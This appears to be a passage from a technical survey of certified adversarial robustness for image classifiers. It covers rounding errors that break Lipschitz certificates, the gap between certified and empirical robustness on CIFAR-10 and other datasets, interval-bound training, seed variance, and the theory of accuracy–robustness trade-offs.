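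The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly. The verified certifier certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, whether or not the network classified them correctly. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 refuted certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

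### The corrected condition

Let m̂ⱼ(x) be the gap between the top class k and a rival j, computed from the network's floating-point scores. The Lipschitz bound applies only to the real-number gap, so a sound argument has to pass from floating point to real numbers at x, use the bound to reach another input x′, and return to floating point there. If E₀ bounds the rounding error in the gap at x and E_ε bounds it throughout the ball of radius ε, Murray's condition is

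m̂ⱼ(x) − Lₖⱼε − E₀ − E_ε > 0 for every rival class j.

The method computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by slightly more than its spectral norm. It then adds new error, which grows with the size of the numbers, the length of the sums and the coarseness of the format. The method also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

If the network can be tested before deployment, running it in both float32 and float64 can tighten these worst-case bounds. The program measures how far the two runs differ at x and how large the hidden units' values actually are. The next table gives certified accuracy for networks running in float32. HIGGS contains particle physics data, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

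| Data | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Corrected | Corrected, with float64 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

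The correction removes more than half of the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 but less than four percentage points elsewhere. CIFAR-10 images have a Euclidean length of about 29, compared with about 10 for EMNIST, which makes the rounding allowance larger. The CIFAR-10 radius is also only half as large, so the allowance is large relative to the margin that the certificate requires even without it. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 0.83 points.

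In float64 the correction does not reduce the number of certified inputs. In float16 the method certifies no inputs because the worst-case error bounds become too large to prove robustness, though some of the predictions may still be robust.

Murray's program rejected all the counterexamples he had found. It also runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a bound on the rounding error, which cut the time for the CIFAR-10 norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds. Rocq, a proof assistant, checked the theory but not the Python program. The theory covers ReLU but not the sigmoid, because computing a sigmoid introduces its own rounding error and the theory requires an activation function to output 0 when its input is 0.

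Bound propagation has the same problem and can lose more certified accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network, Murray adapted GPUPoly, a bound propagation tool, to account for most of the rounding in float32. Certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though GPUPoly only had to cover a smaller region, an ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball.

### Low-precision training

A certificate depends only on the finished weights and the arithmetic that runs them, so training in low precision does not in itself invalidate it. But rounding the weights can make an orthogonal layer no longer orthogonal. For example, a rotation matrix with diagonal entries of 0.6 and off-diagonal entries of 0.8 and −0.8 has norm 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, 0.6 and 0.8 round to about 0.6016 and 0.8008, which raises the norm to 1.0016. A hundred such layers in a row have a Lipschitz constant of about 1.17, so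 a certificate that assumes a constant of 1 gives radii 17% too large. Using upper bounds on the norms of the stored weights would correct this.

Low-precision arithmetic is harder to account for. Murray's bounds become useless once a sum reaches 2,048 terms in float16. The same formula gives a limit of 256 in bfloat16 if the hardware rounds every operation to that format. But hardware often multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in float32, which is more accurate. Murray leaves that case to future work.

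This matters for LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues trained in low precision and whose layers can have thousands of channels. Brau and colleagues note that its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole computation. There is no evidence that LipNeXt's certificates fail at the usual radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Murray's float16 counterexamples had radii at least 15 times smaller, but they came from much smaller networks, and no published error bound covers LipNeXt's arithmetic.

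## How large is the gap between certified and empirical robustness?

People use "the gap" for two different comparisons. The first is within one network, where certified accuracy is lower than accuracy under attack because, for some images, the attack fails but there is no proof that every attack would fail. The second is between networks, where the highest certified accuracy is lower than the highest accuracy under attack, achieved by an adversarially trained network with no certificate. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the first gap can be as small as one percentage point, while the second is more than 33 points.

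### The gap within one network

Recent studies usually measure empirical robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which follow the network's gradients while others only query its outputs. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) compared AutoAttack with a complete verifier on pairs of ReLU networks that share a seven-layer convolutional design. One network in each pair had adversarial training, and the other had certified training, which rewards decisions that a verifier can prove. The verifier ran for up to 600 seconds per image.

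The table combines these pairs with two kinds of network from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The first kind was trained to imitate an adversarially trained network, using only unaltered images. The second is SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz design for ℓ∞ whose units sort values before combining them. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

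| ℓ∞ radius | Training or design | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | unaltered images | 89.9% | 30.7% | at most 30.7% |
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 2/255 | SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% to 67.7% | 56.9% |
| 8/255 | unaltered images | 81.3% | 0.5% | at most 0.5% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
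| 8/255 | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% to 54.8% | 40.4% |

The ranges and "at most" entries follow from the rule that accuracy under attack lies between certified and ordinary accuracy. De Palma's certified figures cover the first 500 test images.

A network can have a small gap without being robust. At 8/255, the gap for the network trained on unaltered images is at most half a point, because AutoAttack fools it on almost every image. The adversarially trained network has the widest gap. At 2/255, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%. Certified training narrows that range to between 64% and 71%, and the resulting network's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 2.5 points lower than the adversarially trained network's.

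Adversarially trained networks can sometimes be certified. De Palma certified one on 17.4% of the first 500 Tiny ImageNet images at the smaller radius of 1/255. Melis and colleagues reported roughly zero certified accuracy for their own adversarially trained networks, but they tried only ten images per network. With a certified accuracy of 17.4%, certification would fail on all ten images about 15% of the time.

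Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a single image. The ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but an attack can change its decision with an ℓ2 perturbation of at most about 0.07, half the usual radius of 36/255 (0.14). The 1-Lipschitz network's decision is proven not to change for perturbations up to 0.24, well beyond that radius.

For whole networks, the measured gap depends heavily on the verifier. Chiu and colleagues trained six CIFAR-10 networks to have small product bounds and tested them at ℓ2 radii of 8/255 or 24/255. Accuracy under the PGD attack was 10.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher than the accuracy certified by the product bound. With SDP-CROWN as the verifier, the difference shrank to 4.5 to 10 points. In all six networks, more than half of the measured gap came from the product bound being loose.

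Ordinary accuracy gives a rougher limit on the gap. The largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of images correctly and certifies 81.7% at 36/255, so the gap at that radius is at most 11 points.

### Training on interval bounds

Most certified training for ReLU networks uses interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest form of bound propagation, which ignores how the units vary together. Suppose a layer's inputs lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, meaning the distances from the centre to each side. The layer multiplies its input by W and adds an offset b. Its outputs then lie in a box with

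centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the same rule for the first layer, without the offset. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval. At the output, training combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for each rival, and computes the cross-entropy loss for this worst case. Lowering that loss lowers an upper limit on the loss that any attack in the box could cause.

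Interval bounds can be very loose. Suppose one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results, with no activation in between, so the output is 2x₁. If each input can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the output can vary by 0.2, but the interval method gives a bound of 0.4 because it treats the two intermediate values as independent, although x₂ always cancels.

Training can avoid weights that cause this problem. In a ReLU network with no negative weights, for example, every unit reaches its upper limit at the same corner of the input box, so the interval for each output is exact. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that IBP training makes a network's interval bounds tighter, and that training on other kinds of bound does not. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that training can similarly tighten the product bound.

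Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it gives an ordinary accuracy of 67.5% and a certified accuracy of 56.0%. Newer methods mix it with adversarial training. The simplest of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) × (loss on an attacked image) + α × (loss from the interval bounds).

The attack underestimates the worst-case loss and the interval bounds overestimate it, so their mixture may do either. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network. MTL-IBP reaches 78.8% ordinary accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds over a smaller box around an adversarial example.

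De Palma's CC-Dist and AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, each add an adversarially trained network as a teacher. In CC-Dist, the certifiable network learns to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. In AD-CERT, it learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the methods Melis and colleagues compared at 2/255, 65.1%, with an ordinary accuracy of 79.2%.

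The gap within the network depends partly on the weight α. When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose, but certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

These refinements have helped far less at 8/255, where certified accuracy has risen only from 35.3% with interval bounds alone to 35.8% with AD-CERT. SortNet reaches 40.4% at this radius, but is eight points behind AD-CERT at 2/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

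### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

The linear bounds described earlier, which enclose each ReLU between two lines, are usually tighter than intervals, but training networks on them has consistently given worse certification results than training on intervals. Melis and colleagues report a 2022 explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter bounds can make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

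A single unit can show how a jump arises. Suppose the unit's input y lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u, and the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(y). Suppose also that a method chooses the lower bound on ReLU(y) that encloses the smaller area, which is the line 0 when −l is larger than u and the line y when u is larger.

- If y lies between −1.01 and 1, the method uses the line 0 and the lower bound on the margin is 0.5.
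- If y lies between −1 and 1.01, the method uses the line y and the lower bound is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

A tiny change to the weights has removed the certificate, although the true minimum is 0.5 in both cases. The gradient does not reflect the jump, so a training step may cross it by accident. The interval method gives 0.5 both times, and its result changes smoothly with the weights.

The difficulty therefore lies in the optimisation, not in tightness itself. Verifiers use tighter bounds on trained networks, where smoothness matters much less. De Palma also cites recent findings that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, as well as attempts to make such training easier.

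### The gap between the best networks

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to its documentation, it mostly covers empirical defences but also accepts provably robust networks. One example in the documentation is a 2019 network with 59.53% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record at this radius to 74%, three points above the previous best. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still described this result as the state of the art.

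The next table compares the highest certified accuracy in the studies by De Palma and by Melis and colleagues with the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Certified | Under attack | Attacked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.1% (AD-CERT) | 73.3% | De Palma's seven-layer network |
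| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.4% (SortNet) | 74% | Bartoldson and colleagues' network |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 28.2% (AD-CERT) | 34.2% | De Palma's seven-layer network |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 14.1% (CC-Dist) | 25.3% | De Palma's seven-layer network |

Only the 8/255 row uses the strongest known empirical defence, so the other rows probably understate the gap. A network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255. The network that scores 74% at 8/255 should therefore score at least 74% at 2/255, which would make the gap there at least nine points.

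LipNeXt has the best deterministic results in ℓ2, though randomized smoothing certifies more ImageNet images at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reaches 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, so no other network, certified or not, can exceed its robust accuracy by more than 18.3 points.

Empirical robustness is also far from perfect. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas for how accuracy under attack grows with network size and with the amount and quality of training data. The formulas predict slow growth and a plateau at about 90%. According to Brau and colleagues, training the 74% network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching the plateau would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

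Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people some of the attacked images that fooled their best network. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer match their original labels. Certified accuracy of 100% may therefore be the wrong target too at a radius of 8/255. If a change of that size turns one object into another, a certificate for the original image would guarantee the wrong answer on the changed one.

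### Where the difference comes from

We can use De Palma's pair of networks at 8/255 to split the gap between the attack record and a typical certified ReLU network into three steps. The last row uses the certified accuracy on the full test set.

| Network and measure | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Record network, under attack | 74% | |
| Seven-layer network with adversarial training, under attack | 41.6% | 32.4 points |
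| Seven-layer network with certified training, under attack | 36.8% | 4.8 points |
| The same network, certified | 35.5% | 1.3 points |

Most of the drop occurs between two adversarially trained networks, so requiring proofs does not explain it. The record network differs from the seven-layer one in scale, training data and training method. When the design stays the same, requiring a proof lowers robust accuracy by about six points and ordinary accuracy by 23. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4% is only about one point below the adversarially trained seven-layer network's accuracy under attack.

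Certified networks might not gain 32 points from the same resources. The error of interval bounds grows with depth, so a larger network may be harder to certify. More data does help 1-Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. This rate cannot continue for long, because going from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to 300 million takes more than twelve doublings, which would add over 60 points.

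### Comparisons that mislead

LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the record accuracy of 74% under attack, but the two figures are for different perturbations. The certificate covers an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which allows every colour value to change at once by only about 0.65/255. The attack can change every value by 8/255, about twelve times as much.

Dhar and colleagues present their method as narrowing the gap between certified and empirical robustness, but their main comparison is between ℓ2 certificates and ℓ∞ attacks. These bound different quantities, so the difference between them does not measure the gap. Their certificate also has a doubtful step. They show that each block of the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and infer the same limit for any stack of blocks. Composing two functions that each double their input gives a constant of 4, so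 the limit for a stack needs a separate proof.

Certified accuracy never exceeds accuracy under attack on the same images, but it can appear to when the two are measured on different images. For one Tiny ImageNet network, De Palma lists 32.6% certified accuracy on the first 500 images and 32.3% accuracy under attack on the full set. Certified accuracy on the full set is 27.9%. For a certified accuracy near 65%, the standard error from the choice of test images is about half a percentage point with 10,000 images, two points with 500 and more than three with 200.

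Certified accuracy also depends on training details. De Palma's CC-Dist network certified 64.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues trained the method in their own set-up, it certified 59.8%. They attribute most of the difference to the choice of teacher and acknowledge that more tuning might reduce it. The 4.8-point drop is ten times AD-CERT's lead over the original CC-Dist result.

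### Variation between training runs

The random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training images, so two runs of the same program with different seeds produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the seed and tried to certify 100 images per network with α,β-CROWN. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detected frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

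Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including those on LipNeXt and BRONet. None gave confidence intervals, and their largest reported improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing.

Their evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. The ten networks had ordinary training and were tested at a radius where certified robustness changes fastest, with the average dropping from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Because the drop is so steep, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius at which a typical network can be certified. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, so some of the variation may come from differences in proof time rather than robustness.

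Networks with certified training vary much less between runs. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times for each setting. The 95% confidence interval for the average certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255, which implies a standard deviation of roughly half a point or less. The benefit of using a teacher is credible at 2/255, because certified accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.4% and the confidence intervals do not overlap. At 8/255, the rise from 34.9% to 35.1% is well within the variation between runs.

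AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist's published results is less secure because it is only 0.3 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and certified accuracy differed by 0.1 to 0.5 points between two sets of AD-CERT runs. On Tiny ImageNet, the second run used a less carefully tuned setting, and its certified accuracy fell below CC-Dist's.

The 11-paper survey does not show how much results for 1-Lipschitz networks vary between runs. If they vary about as much as De Palma measured, chance could explain LipNeXt's 0.6-point lead over a BRONet of similar size on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, but could not plausibly explain its eight-point lead over LiResNet on ImageNet at a radius of 1.

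## Does a small Lipschitz constant have to cost accuracy?

Certified networks usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks do. In De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.2% to 55.1%. A small Lipschitz constant does not in itself cause this loss. There may be no accurate classifier with large certified radii, or one may exist but the networks cannot represent it, the training images are too few to identify it, or training fails to find it.

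### The constant alone costs nothing

If a network's scores have Lipschitz constant L, dividing them all by L gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that makes the same decisions. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that, for two classes, the signed distance to any decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function that reproduces that boundary. In their experiments, one 1-Lipschitz network learned a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a curve with ever finer spikes. Another fitted random labels on CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 classes) to 99.96% accuracy.

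Dividing the scores by L does not enlarge the certified radii. A 1-Lipschitz network can have an intricate decision boundary, but images near that boundary still have small radii. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from requiring a large certified radius.

Ordinary networks do not need their large Lipschitz constants for accuracy either. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up the network's scores, so L grows without limit. When Béthune and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST for 25 passes through the data, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

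### How the loss sets the trade-off

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the loss determines which images get large margins. With two classes, a single score f(x) and a label y of 1 or −1, Béthune and colleagues use the loss

ln(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))).

A large τ corresponds to a low temperature in the losses described earlier, and it pushes the network towards the highest possible training accuracy. For a small τ, the loss is approximately ln 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2, so training maximises the average of y·f(x), which is the certified radius, counted as negative when the answer is wrong.

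Maximising this average can lower accuracy. Take six points on a line, with class A at 0, 0 and 2 and class B at 1, 3 and 3. The 1-Lipschitz functions with the highest average are the straight lines f(x) = T − x, which average 5/6 for any T. None of them classifies all six points correctly, because a straight line changes sign only once. A 1-Lipschitz function that does must fall, rise and fall again, which keeps its average below 2/3.

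In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture twice on CIFAR-10, changing only a parameter of the loss. One version reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy but 0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The other reached 76.8% ordinary accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at the same radius. No setting they tried did well on both measures.

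### Separated classes allow both

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) proves that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier with a robust radius of ε. This classifier assigns each input x to the class whose nearest member is closest to x.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by δ changes each of these distances by at most ‖δ‖. At an input in class A, the distance to A is 0 and the distance to any other class is at least 2ε. After the move, the distance to A is at most ‖δ‖ and the distance to any other class is at least 2ε − ‖δ‖, so the decision cannot change while ‖δ‖ < ε. Yang and colleagues state the theorem for local Lipschitz constants, but the triangle inequality holds everywhere, so the same proof gives a small global constant.

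They then measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The last column shows half the smaller of the two measured distances.

| Data | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Radius that the separation allows |
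|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In every dataset, images of different classes are far enough apart that balls of the usual radius around them do not overlap. The same is true for MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where the network that Tjeng and colleagues measured was robust on only 74% of test images. At 0.4, the largest radius in that study, the balls around some training images of different classes overlap, so no classifier could be robust on all of them.

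The theorem of Leino and colleagues described earlier relies on the same separation. It shows that a global constant can certify any finite set of inputs that local constants can, even with more than two classes. Requiring a global constant therefore doesn't, in principle, limit which finite sets can be certified.

A small Lipschitz constant does conflict with high accuracy if classes are very close or overlap. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a classifier with no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant near two close training points from different classes. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier constructed data on which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. One input value matches the label with occasional errors, and each of the others is only weakly related to the label. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example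 overlap, because the weakly related values follow bell curves with infinite tails. The proof also requires a perturbation at least as large as the distance between the centres of those curves, but the perturbations usually used on images are much smaller than the separation between classes.

The measurements cover particular images, and new photographs might be closer together. The construction also requires access to every possible member of each class. With only a training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image and may well be wrong.

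### What standard layers cannot represent in ℓ∞

Even if a suitable classifier exists, a given type of network may be unable to represent it, as in the ℓ∞ limit of Zhang and colleagues described earlier. For the task of checking whether d binary values are all 1, the separation between classes allows a radius of 1/2, but networks with elementwise activations and an ℓ∞ constant of at most 1 per layer cannot certify every input at a radius above 1/(2d).

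A counting argument explains this limit:

1. Start with all inputs at 1, switch input i to 0, and record how much each unit changes. Then add up each unit's changes over all d choices of i.
2. In the first layer, a unit's change is at most the absolute weight on input i. An ℓ∞ constant of 1 means that these weights add up to at most 1, so the unit's total change is at most 1.
3. An activation with slope at most 1 cannot increase any of these changes. The next layer again uses absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so the total for each unit stays at most 1, however deep the network is.
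4. The gap between the two output scores therefore has a total of at most 2. For at least one choice of i, it changes by no more than 2/d.
5. That change has to turn a positive margin into a negative one, so one of the two margins is at most 1/d. In ℓ∞ the certified radius is half the margin, which gives 1/(2d).

The argument holds for any width, depth or elementwise activation, including the absolute value. So the problem isn't only that norm-limited ReLU networks cannot represent |x|.

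An ordinary ReLU network with larger weights does not have this limitation. For inputs between 0 and 1, it can compute the larger of two values as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b). The ℓ∞ constant of this function is 1, but the two weight matrices each have norm 2, so the product bound is 4. Limiting each layer's norm separately excludes this network even though its true constant is small.

One solution is to change what a unit computes. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each unit outputs ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the distance from its input to a learned point w plus an offset. If w is all ones, the distance is 0 at w and 1 at every other combination of zeros and ones. Starting from w, switching any single input changes the output by 1, so these changes add up to d rather than 1 across all d inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of such units can represent every function of zeros and ones.

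Sorting also works, because the smallest of d values drops from 1 to 0 when any one of them does. MaxMin sorts only pairs, so it needs many layers to compare all the inputs. When a MaxMin network with M layers approximates the largest of d inputs between 0 and 1, its error on some input is at least 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d. With 784 inputs and four layers, this bound is 0.495, while always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 0.5. Earlier ℓ∞ experiments with MaxMin had used at most four layers.

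SortNet, by Zhang and colleagues, sorts all the inputs to each unit and gives the sorted values geometrically decreasing weights. To avoid sorting during training, it randomly sets some values to zero and takes the largest that remains. For nonnegative values, the average result equals the weighted sum of the sorted values. SortNet certified 98.14% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1 and 93.40% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, its ordinary accuracy was only 54.8%, so removing this limit on what the network can represent did not remove the accuracy loss.

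### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

A network may also have too few parameters. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), considered models that fit n training points in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, which means that they have partly memorised the noise. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, they proved that the Lipschitz constant of a model with p parameters is then at least of the order of

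√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. Keeping the constant moderate therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas about n can be enough to fit the points without regard to smoothness.

The proof relies on the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average over most of a sphere in high dimension d. The probability that one fixed function matches the noise at n random points is therefore roughly e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L².

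The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with this concentration property, or from a mixture of not too many such distributions. It also assumes that the labels contain some randomness, the parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which is within the range of LipNeXt's sizes. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have colour values, so the relevant d may be much smaller than 3,072.

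The law of robustness applies to models that fit noise in the training labels. Fitting that noise does not help on new images, so the law does not show that smooth classifiers must have low test accuracy. A model can predict new labels as well as possible without memorising any noise, and the theorem does not limit how smooth such a model can be. Having nd parameters also does not guarantee that training will find a smooth fit.

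### Robust learning can need far more data

Prach and Lampert prove that a shortage of data alone can prevent robust learning. In their example, every input value except the last is randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last value is tiny, but its sign also gives the label. An ordinary classifier can always be right by using the last value alone. An attacker can erase that value with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule.

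With 50,000 training points, the construction uses 23 input values. The first 22 have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set contains at most 1.2% of them. If the rule that assigns labels is arbitrary, a learning algorithm can only guess the labels of the other combinations. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule.

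CIFAR-10 resembles this example in some ways. Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained networks on images that kept only some of these components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified test accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
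| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of test images from them. These components are small enough that changes of size 36/255 can hide the information in them, so a robust network has to rely on the larger ones. Those are harder to learn from, at least when only the first 16 are available. An ordinary network trained on these 16 fitted at least 99% of the training images but correctly classified only 43% of the test images.

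Prach and Lampert also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep computation equal. Certified accuracy rose by about five points with each doubling of the data, the rate mentioned earlier. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. Fully connected and convolutional networks performed almost equally after long training, so building in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related seems to do little for robust classification.

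On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy hardly rose at first, and on MNIST it levelled off near the top. With up to a million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size.

The distances between images may explain why progress is slow. Prach and Lampert found that the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks with the size n of the training set roughly as n^(−1/28), so doubling the data brings the nearest image only about 2.4% closer. They estimate that a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10³¹ training images to have one within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 of a test image. Neural networks can generalise better than nearest-neighbour classifiers, so they may need fewer.

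### Which explanation fits best

Judging by the separation measurements, an accurate and robust classifier probably exists for the standard datasets and radii. The main reservation is that people misjudged some of the CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, so a small part of the accuracy loss at that radius may be unavoidable.

Limited capacity does not explain the results on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 either. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network until it had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. Its certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, because the network can fit the training images robustly, but those images don't determine which robust fit will work on new ones.

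Adversarial training leaves a similar gap for ℓ∞ perturbations. Yang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an adversarially trained network withstood the PGD attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap for all three robust training methods they tried. With the method that had the highest accuracy under attack, dropout raised that accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without more data.

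A failure of optimisation is harder to rule out. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) describes a cryptographic example by Degwekar and colleagues in which the first bit of each input reveals the label. An attacker can flip that bit, and recovering the label from the remaining bits requires a secret key. A robust classifier exists, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it without the key, however much data is available. Nothing suggests that photographs encode their labels this way. The near-perfect fit to the CIFAR-10 training set also shows that optimisation can succeed there, although it took 3,000 passes through the data.

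Loose bounds account for a smaller part of the shortfall in certified accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with GloRo, the largest slope Leino and colleagues could find was about 70% of the product bound. If that slope were the true constant, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64%.

The data explanation is therefore strongest for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, and LipNeXt's results support it. Trained with generated images, the largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt came within half a point of the ordinary accuracy that Prach and Lampert's network reached when trained for accuracy alone. It still certified most images. But LipNeXt is a much larger network, and generated images can bring in information from other data. Prach and Lampert note that the developers of an earlier 1-Lipschitz network had filtered their generated images with a model trained on 940 million other images.

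On larger datasets, capacity and optimisation probably matter more. Hu and colleagues report that earlier Lipschitz networks often underfitted even CIFAR-100, and LipNeXt continued to improve on ImageNet up to two billion parameters. ImageNet may also have too little data, since its 1.28 million training images amount to only about 1,300 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The cause is less clear for certified training in ℓ∞ at 8/255, because Prach and Lampert's experiments cover only ℓ2 and standard layers have the additional limit that Zhang and colleagues proved.
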